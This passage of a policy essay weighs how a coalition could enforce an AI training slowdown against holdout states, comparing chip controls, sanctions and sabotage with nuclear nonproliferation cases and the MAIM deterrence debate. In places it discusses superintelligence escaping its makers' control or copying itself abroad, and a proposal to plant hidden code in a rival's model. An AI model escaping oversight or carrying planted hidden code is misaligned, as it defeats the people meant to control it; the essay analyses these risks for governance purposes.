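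The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet again until 1991, when the world was discovering how much equipment Iraq had bought for its nuclear weapons program. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction at the request of the United States, although India still had not joined the NPT and had tested again in 1998. A government considering defying a slowdown could reasonably conclude that other states may eventually forgive a successful holdout if it is useful enough to them.

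### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India. The United States blocked its attempt to buy a French reprocessing plant, but by then Pakistan had another way to make bomb material. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Khan went home in late 1975 with copied designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

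Pakistan then bought the parts individually from companies across Europe. Export officers were looking for complete enrichment plants, and a valve or a power converter on its own often needed no licence. China reportedly supplied a bomb design and enough enriched uranium for about two weapons.

The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1977 and again in 1979. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, later said of the objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being" (quoted in Maddux and Macdonald). In 1981 the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years. The United States asked Pakistan not to test a bomb or announce that it had one, and did not cut off aid again until 1990, after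 the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. Pakistan tested in 1998, two weeks after India.

The controls failed twice, first when Khan took the knowledge out of the country that held it, and again when Washington eased the pressure while Pakistan was learning to make bombs. A slowdown could fail in the second way whenever a holdout had something else the great powers wanted, such as an airbase, oil or a vote.

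From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, then to North Korea and Libya, using workshops and traders in countries including Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and the Emirates. The suppliers' club's rules did not apply to the network because it sold technology that a state had already stolen from the club. The original controls were not designed for customers who became suppliers themselves.

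The three buyers got different results. Libya had plenty of money but few nuclear engineers. It bought centrifuges and a bomb design, but many of the parts were still in their crates when a ship carrying more was intercepted in October 2003. Muammar Qaddafi gave up the programme that December in exchange for an end to sanctions. Iran started from the same point but had more engineers, and it built a large enrichment industry of its own. North Korea used the centrifuges as a second route to a bomb it was already making from plutonium.

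### North Korea leaves the treaty

North Korea needed few foreign suppliers. It mined its own uranium and built a reactor based on a published British design from the 1950s. It joined the NPT in 1985, but in the early 1990s inspectors found that it had separated more plutonium than it had admitted.

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium work in return for oil, two civilian reactors and better relations. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, notes that the freeze held for eight years. North Korea then turned out to have a secret enrichment programme, but the United States had already repeatedly delayed the promised benefits. The deal collapsed in late 2002. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

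Other countries had little leverage over North Korea. It traded little with the United States, and China, its main trading partner, feared a collapse on its border more than a North Korean bomb. Isolated states would be just as hard to pressure during a slowdown, but they would have to get AI chips from abroad, whereas North Korea mined its own uranium.

### Why sanctions look as if they fail

Sanctions rarely stop a nuclear programme that has already started. In the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, Matthew Fuhrmann reports Miller's count of three successes in 22 cases (about 14 per cent). But Miller argues that this count misses most of the effect of sanctions.

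A government that depends heavily on the United States and expects sanctions never starts a nuclear weapons programme. Washington then has no reason to impose sanctions, and the record shows no success. Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and the threat of sanctions deters 16 of them. The other four have already decided that they can live with sanctions, and only one gives in after Washington imposes them. The observed success rate of sanctions is 25 per cent, although the policy stopped 17 of the 20 governments.

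In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tests the theory that the threat of US sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons, using countries from 1950 to 2000. From the late 1970s, after Congress had written sanctions into law, states that depended on the United States became less likely to start a weapons programme. The governments that still tried were mostly isolated and inward-looking, and had less to lose. South Korea and Taiwan also fit the theory. They had started their programmes before the laws existed, when the threat was less believable, and changed course once they saw that it was serious.

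The reviewers of Miller's book point out that other things changed in the same years. The NPT took effect in 1970 and the suppliers began to coordinate in 1975, so some of the decline probably came from the treaty or from nuclear technology becoming harder to buy. Coe also doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than punishments. France and Pakistan ignored American offers because they expected to get the benefits anyway, and that expectation would make a threat fail too.

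All nine of the strongest candidates buy their AI chips from American companies, and most rely on the United States for their defence. By Miller's reasoning, a believable threat to cut them off would deter most of them, and outsiders would never see it working. The threat would be least believable at the start, before the coalition had punished anyone, so some states would begin work that they would not have risked a few years later. If the coalition reacted firmly to the first of them, it could expect that state to back down, as South Korea did under American pressure.

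A threat also needs a believable promise that the pressure will end if the target complies. In the CNAS commentary, Miller argues that the United States has undermined its own sanctions by punishing states that complied. It kept sanctions on Iraq after Iraq had dismantled its programmes, and later invaded the country. It backed the air campaign that brought down Qaddafi eight years after Libya disarmed, and it left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to it. A holdout offered chips in exchange for inspections would know this history and would probably want the chips before it allowed inspections.

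### A Japanese company and Soviet submarines

Controls can also fail because a company in a cooperating country violates them for profit. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM. Members had to agree unanimously on what to restrict, but each enforced the rules on its own companies.

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large, quiet submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the control systems. COCOM rules forbade the sale, so the exporters described the machines as a simpler model in their licence applications. The four most advanced machines sold for about $17 million.

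An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in late 1985. Japanese officials asked Toshiba Machine about it and accepted its denial. They took the matter seriously only after Washington pressed them with more evidence. By 1987, the machines had been working in a Leningrad shipyard for years. A Japanese court fined the company two million yen, then less than $20,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences, but the US Congress banned the company's products for three years.

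American estimates of the cost of regaining the lost advantage ran to billions of dollars. Those estimates were probably too high, since Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, and a Norwegian police inquiry found that companies in several other Western countries had made similar sales. But even a small fraction of the estimated cost would have far exceeded what the exporters earned.

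The chip trade has the same gap between private profit and public harm, with much more money at stake. A slowdown does have one advantage over COCOM, which is that useful violations would be harder to hide. Four milling machines were enough to be useful, and a clerk could conceal them with a false description. The example of a dangerous model needs 160,000 H100s, so a company would have to make many false declarations to supply it.

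### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The comparison is attractive because both technologies depend on a scarce input that inspectors can count.

Chips are in some ways easier to control than plutonium. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and civilian stocks of separated plutonium exceed 300 tonnes, so its inspectors have to notice if less than 0.003 per cent of the total goes missing. A coalition could lose track of almost 1 per cent of the world's AI chips before the missing chips were enough to complete the example run in 90 days. Chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands.

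A bomb will need about as much plutonium in ten years as it does now, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a dangerous model needs. Nuclear inspectors have never faced a similar problem. A coalition would have to account for chips more and more strictly just to maintain the same level of protection.

A bigger difference is that copying an AI model is much easier than copying a nuclear program. Khan's stolen drawings saved Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to build thousands of centrifuges and run them for years, which Libya never managed to do. A model's weights are the finished product, and anyone who obtains them can send a copy to every other holdout the same day. If a coalition failed to stop one theft, many states could soon have the model, although each would still need a lot of computing power to develop it further.

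AI is also worth far more commercially than nuclear weapons, which have no civilian customers. Washington was able to settle the South Korean case by threatening one loan and letting France recover its costs. By contrast, Megaspeed alone bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers. Paying suppliers to turn down forbidden orders would cost much more than in the 1970s, and more companies would lobby against the rules.

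About 30 countries have nuclear power stations, but almost every large organisation uses AI, so a secret AI project would have more legitimate users to hide among. Yet Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with civilian nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, because their programmes attract monitoring and give them more to lose from sanctions. A country whose hospitals and banks relied on chips or models from the coalition would be in much the same position. This strengthens the case for selling countries outside the coalition access to chips and models under inspection.

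The comparison is weakest on speed. In the table, the nuclear programmes that led to a test took between ten and 26 years, which left time for missed signals, failed talks and changes of government. The United States took about 15 months to go from its first intelligence about South Korea to the cancellation of the French plant. That would be quick enough against a state 18 months behind the frontier that needed three years to catch up, but much too slow against a host that seized a very large data centre and could finish the example run in about two months.

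### Could a slowdown survive one success?

The nonproliferation regime has survived every new nuclear state so far. Coe points out that after six countries had acquired nuclear weapons, the United States was still able to stop most others from doing so, which suggests that one state's success doesn't push many others to follow. South Korea and Japan have remained in the NPT despite North Korea's nuclear tests.

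Violations still damaged the regime. Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist, finds in data from 1968 to 2010 that members were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons when more violations had occurred recently. His finding is compatible with Coe's argument if each violation encourages only a few governments to pursue weapons and the great powers can still deal with them. An AI slowdown might be less able to withstand this because, although fewer states could race, each would need less time.

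The regime could survive these failures largely because the countries enforcing it kept their own weapons. North Korea's first bombs did not make it stronger than the United States or China, and both could threaten to retaliate if it used them. In a slowdown, the enforcers would have to stop their own development at a level of AI capability that another state could pass. For that part of the problem, the treaties in which the superpowers limited their own missiles and warheads are a closer match than the NPT, under which they restrained other states.

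A holdout could succeed in three ways, and the nuclear record is a useful guide to only two of them. If it only trained a model above the MIRI threshold, it would break the coalition's rule without gaining anything the participants lacked. That would resemble India's 1974 test, which led the suppliers to tighten their rules. If it reached the paused frontier, it would resemble Pakistan or North Korea. The world would be more dangerous, but the participants would have equally good models and far more chips to run them on.

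The nuclear record offers no precedent for a holdout that goes well beyond the frontier. A new nuclear state can't use its first bomb to design a much better one within months, and its bombs don't escape its control and copy themselves to other countries. If advanced AI could do either, deterrence might come too late. The nuclear record can reasonably reassure people who expect AI to bring gradual gains that others can match, but not those who think the first superintelligence could be decisive or uncontrollable, because they believe the coalition would have to succeed every time.

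## What could the participants do to a holdout?

A coalition could reward a holdout for joining, cut off its supplies or attack its data centres. The MIRI draft provides for all three. Cutting off chips can be used against the most holdouts, because a government can refuse a reward and a coalition is unlikely to attack a nuclear power.

### From rewards to force

Members would get access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful work. Richer members would give poorer ones technical help and pay part of their costs, according to MIRI's post on countries outside the agreement. Members could also buy chipmaking equipment, but less easily than chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the whole Executive Council would have to approve each equipment sale, even between members, because a state might otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

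The ban on selling AI chips to outsiders would extend to chipmaking equipment, and members would need permission to export even advanced chips that aren't designed for AI. The draft leaves the definitions to an annex, but a broad definition could cover the processors in phones and laptops, which would hurt countries that have no interest in racing to build frontier AI.

Participants could also ban imports of AI services developed in holdout states. This would hurt a country that hoped to sell cheap AI abroad but would hardly affect a government training a model for its own use.

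The ban on helping forbidden research abroad would cover companies as well as individuals. It would apply, for example, to a company in one country that employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third. MIRI wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to do such work, and would discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to holdout states. The threat of arrest should deter anyone who hopes to go home, but it would do less to stop someone who had already accepted a new citizenship and a large salary.

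If these measures failed, members could restrict trade more widely, freeze assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. The nuclear record suggests that such sanctions work best as a threat, before a government has committed to a programme.

The draft calls the last step Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to, could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centres. It wouldn't need the council's approval first, but it would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the threat had gone. It could not annex territory or use the attack to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. According to MIRI's *Summary*, they would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures"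 by those enforcing the ban on outsiders, but would not have to enforce it themselves.

### What a departing member would owe

A member could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond what they readily find in earlier treaties. They want to avoid a repeat of what happened when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear facilities.

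A year would give a state enough time to cheat. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete the earlier example of a dangerous training run in under five months, so inspectors would have to shut down its large clusters when it gave notice and argue later about where they should go. A government that wanted to race would also be unlikely to hand over its chips just because a treaty required it. The duty to do so would mainly help because a refusal would be an unmistakable warning.

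Scher and colleagues mention stronger guarantees that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working. They think secure controls of this kind would take another two to five years to develop. Members could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

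Strict exit rules could deter the states the coalition most needs. South Korea might soon have a quarter of a million Nvidia chips. If it joined and later left, it would have to give them up, but if it never joined, it could keep them and lose only access to new ones. The coalition would therefore have to make membership valuable enough to outweigh losing the option to keep those chips outside it. The rules would also be unequal in practice, since nobody could make the United States or China surrender its chips.

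### Which measures suit which states?

States that host large data centres are the easiest to pressure. The Emirates want to become a centre of AI computing and need American chips, staff and software to do it, so they would lose a great deal from a cut-off. The coalition would have to apply this pressure before a large delivery of chips, because a cut-off after delivery would take effect too slowly to stop a training run. It would also be awkward for the United States to bomb these data centres, because American companies own much of the hardware.

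States with their own AI developers are better supplied with researchers than with chips. The ban on assistance would matter more to them, because it would cut their companies off from American cloud providers, investors and research partners. An import ban would also threaten the foreign sales of companies such as Mistral and Cohere, but it would have less effect if many countries stayed out together. If the whole European Union refused to join, for example, Mistral would still have a large home market.

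Threats would work poorly against supplier states such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, because the coalition couldn't cut them off without disrupting its own chip supply. A pause would weaken these states' position somewhat, since participants would need fewer new chips, but it would also reduce TSMC's and ASML's sales and give both companies a reason to look for other customers. The coalition could instead offer to buy a minimum number of chips or machines each year, and could also offer these states a seat on the Executive Council.

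Isolated states have too little trade left for further sanctions to do much, so the coalition would have to focus on smugglers and on the neighbours that goods pass through, above all China in North Korea's case. Isolated states also have so few advanced chips that the coalition could settle for containing them for years without making them sign an agreement.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The idea of attacking data centres predates the MIRI draft. In 2023 MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in Time magazine that countries in a moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a passage quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) developed a broader theory. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who now leads AI at Meta.

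Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all others. Its rivals would foresee this and would rather sabotage the project than wait. If every state expected its own project to be sabotaged, none would try to gain sole control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. The attacks would begin with spying and covert sabotage, and could escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They want states to agree in advance which projects are intolerable and to make their data centres easier to inspect, so that nobody attacks because of a misunderstanding.

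Most of the debate concerns the United States and China. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence stable. Everyone recognises a missile launch, but AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Developers might hide their work or divide it among many sites, and they could rebuild what an attack destroyed. The victim might also strike back, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

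Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that nuclear retaliation is the wrong comparison, because sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds. It therefore doesn't require the attacker to survive a first strike or the victim to know who was responsible. They propose drawing one clear line at a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human help. They argue that some vagueness can be useful elsewhere. For example, nobody knows exactly how severe a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a war, and nobody has tried to find out.

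Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts the chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI by at least six months at about 25 per cent. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China expects an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it then attacks hard enough to cause such a delay, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. For a coalition facing a small holdout, the first figure would be close to 100 per cent, because both great powers would already have agreed that the work was dangerous. That alone raises the result to 36 per cent, and the other two figures should also be higher when the target can't retaliate.

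A slowdown agreement would also supply part of the missing red line by limiting the size of training runs. But nobody is likely to start a war over a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can complete in a month. The draft reserves force for work aimed at superintelligence, and a holdout could always say that its model was for medicine. The coalition would still have to decide how far above the threshold a run must be before it used force, and a holdout could approach that level in small steps.

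Finding the right target would be even harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about those with 1,000. A holdout could divide the 160,000 chips in the example among 17 sites with fewer than 10,000 each. If the coalition found and destroyed half the chips, the run would take 180 days instead of 90, provided the remaining sites could work together.

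False alarms could be as dangerous as missed projects, a problem Jason Ross Arnold raises in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Suppose analysts examine 20 suspicious sites, only one of which is dangerous, and have a 90% chance of judging each one correctly. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, about two in three attacks would hit the wrong place. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said was linked to chemical weapons, but it never produced convincing proof.

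Better security could remove the milder options. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that deterrence by sabotage needs projects secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt. A holdout that expected sabotage would try to keep both out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) expects that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone, and warns that this would be dangerously unstable.

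Sabotage may also be too mild to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from the RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and others that a state whose project is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives the project up voluntarily. A government might therefore go ahead anyway. In the earlier example of a state with a 20 per cent chance of success, joining was the better choice only if the coalition had a more than 80 per cent chance of stopping the programme.

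### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Four attacks show how hard it is to predict what force will achieve.

| Attack | Main damage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A French-built reactor | Disputed; may have sped up work on a bomb |
| Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
| Iran, about 2009–10 (Stuxnet) | About 1,000 centrifuges | From very little to about two years |
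| Iran, June 2025 | Most of its enrichment capacity | From a few months to "many years" |

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium in secret, although Israel's government believed that destroying it had prevented a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a much more determined covert programme. Iraq switched to enriching uranium at hidden sites and was still working on a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War stopped it.

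The attack on Syria was more successful. Syria had one reactor, built with North Korean help, and few people who could replace it. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the attack for over a decade, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to deny what he had lost and avoid retaliating. Israel bombed the reactor about six months after obtaining photographs of its interior. A holdout with 160,000 H100s could have finished its training run in half that time.

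Stuxnet was a computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, that made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Some American officials thought it and related sabotage had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Sceptics point out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept producing more enriched uranium. A similar attack could quietly spoil a training run. Delaney suggests that an attacker might also plant hidden code in a model, or merely claim to have done so, so that the holdout's government couldn't trust it with anything important.

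In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days, and the United States joined in. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported for the Associated Press that an early American intelligence report estimated the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back only a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years. Israel's atomic energy commission said "many years", although Israeli officials privately estimated two, according to a CNN report cited in Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two*. Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, thought Iran could resume enrichment within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. He also worried that nobody knew where Iran's enriched uranium was.

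Seventeen months later, inspectors still had not returned to any of the bombed sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran has declared but not let the IAEA inspect. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the agency knows neither the plant's exact location nor whether it contains nuclear material. Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The bombing destroyed equipment but left inspectors knowing less about what remained.

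An attack on a data centre could gain more time than one on an Iranian enrichment plant, because Iran can make its own centrifuges and almost no holdout could make AI chips. But if the holdout could still buy replacements despite the cut-off, it would lose only the time needed to rebuild, about 22 months in the Emirates. The attack would also have to come before training ended, because afterwards the government could keep copies of the model in any number of places and run them on far fewer chips than training required.

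### Nuclear powers and allies

Force is least plausible against Russia, India, France and Israel because each has nuclear weapons, although Israel doesn't acknowledge its arsenal. France is also a NATO ally of the United States, and Israel is one of its closest partners. Even if a strike destroyed every chip in one of these countries, the coalition would have risked nuclear war over a danger that many governments would still consider speculative.

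Cyberattacks are a little more realistic, because governments already use them against each other and can deny responsibility. But a nuclear power might mistake an intrusion into a government data centre for preparation for a larger attack, particularly if its armed forces used the same computers.

The coalition would therefore depend on chip controls. These would work better than the four countries' military strength might suggest, because none of the four makes advanced AI chips. At the earlier rates, the 9,000 chips that reached Russia would take 4.4 years to complete the example run, and the 38,000 in India's national programme would take about a year, if they were all as fast as H100s and the government took over every one. India would be the more urgent problem, but it also has more to gain from legal access to new chips.

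Each country would need a different approach. China buys much of Russia's oil and supplies much of its electronics, so Beijing would have to apply most of the pressure on Moscow. France has signed the Paris Call and has a developer that depends on Nvidia, and it might join in return for a say in how the rules work. The United States has leverage over Israel because it supplies the country with weapons and chips. But it tolerated Israel's nuclear programme for decades, so China would want evidence that Washington was holding Israel to the same rules. India could point out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception for its nuclear programme in 2008 and ask for another.

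If one of these states already had enough chips to train a dangerous model and refused every offer, the participants would have to accept the risk. They could advance slowly to stay ahead, and prepare their societies for what the holdout might build. Researchers at RAND have proposed similar preparations for a race between the great powers. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes discouraging conflict by making the AI industry better able to survive disruption. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) favors mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience would be enough, because some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to use than to defend against. Resilience would offer even less protection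 against a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control.

### Is it legal, and who would decide?

Most of the draft's milder measures are fairly easy to defend legally. A country can generally refuse to sell its own chips or forbid its citizens to help a foreign programme. Import bans could violate trade agreements, though governments would probably invoke the national security exceptions in those agreements.

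Military force is much harder to justify. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could threaten everyone so quickly that states might have to act beforehand. Israel made a similar argument after bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

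Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could itself be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. The argument is more convincing against a great power trying to disarm its rivals than against a smaller country trying to catch up. The smaller country's project could still be dangerous if its system escaped, but governments disagree about how likely that is.

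A treaty wouldn't solve the legal problem, because it binds only the states that accept it. Members can promise not to punish each other for attacking a holdout, but they can't sign away the holdout's rights. The Security Council could authorise force against a holdout, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia all have vetoes. France and Russia could each block action against themselves, so the legal route would be unavailable in two of the hardest cases.

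The draft would also give the United States and China great power over everyone else. The Executive Council would review every attack, but it decides unanimously, so either country could bomb a holdout and then block a finding that it had gone too far. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because it reflects where power over AI lies and can decide quickly, which explains why it might work but doesn't give other countries a reason to consider it fair.

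The two powers would accept the same limits on training as everyone else, which the nuclear powers did not do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That would give them a good answer to complaints of unfairness, though they would still have the best existing models and most of the chips. Letting members outside the council judge whether an attack was justified would make the system fairer without slowing the first response.

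### What coercion would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. People in a holdout country would lose more, because their hospitals and companies might be unable to get chips even for permitted work. Under the draft agreement, any country could avoid this by joining. Members could keep running existing models under supervision and continue research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. That is a reasonable answer to a government that wants to race, but it is harsh on one that can't afford the inspections. The coalition could exempt countries without large clusters, or rent them computing power under the same monitoring as its members.

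Coercion might also encourage states to make their own chips. India's space programme is a precedent. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia cancelled a plan to give India the technology for a powerful type of rocket engine. Russia still sold India some finished engines, but India set out to build its own and didn't fly one successfully until 2014. An advanced chip industry needs far more suppliers than a rocket engine does, and China's experience suggests that even very large spending doesn't replace them quickly.

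This danger therefore depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Over three to five years, a holdout would probably run short of working chips long before it could make good ones. Over the decades MIRI envisions, several holdouts could pool their money and engineers, and a supplier state that felt badly treated could help them begin. The draft would restrict chipmaking equipment and research on better chips to prevent this, but those restrictions would also give outsiders a stronger reason to develop their own. Selling them chips for use under inspection would weaken that reason, and the coalition could stop the sales if a government refused inspections.
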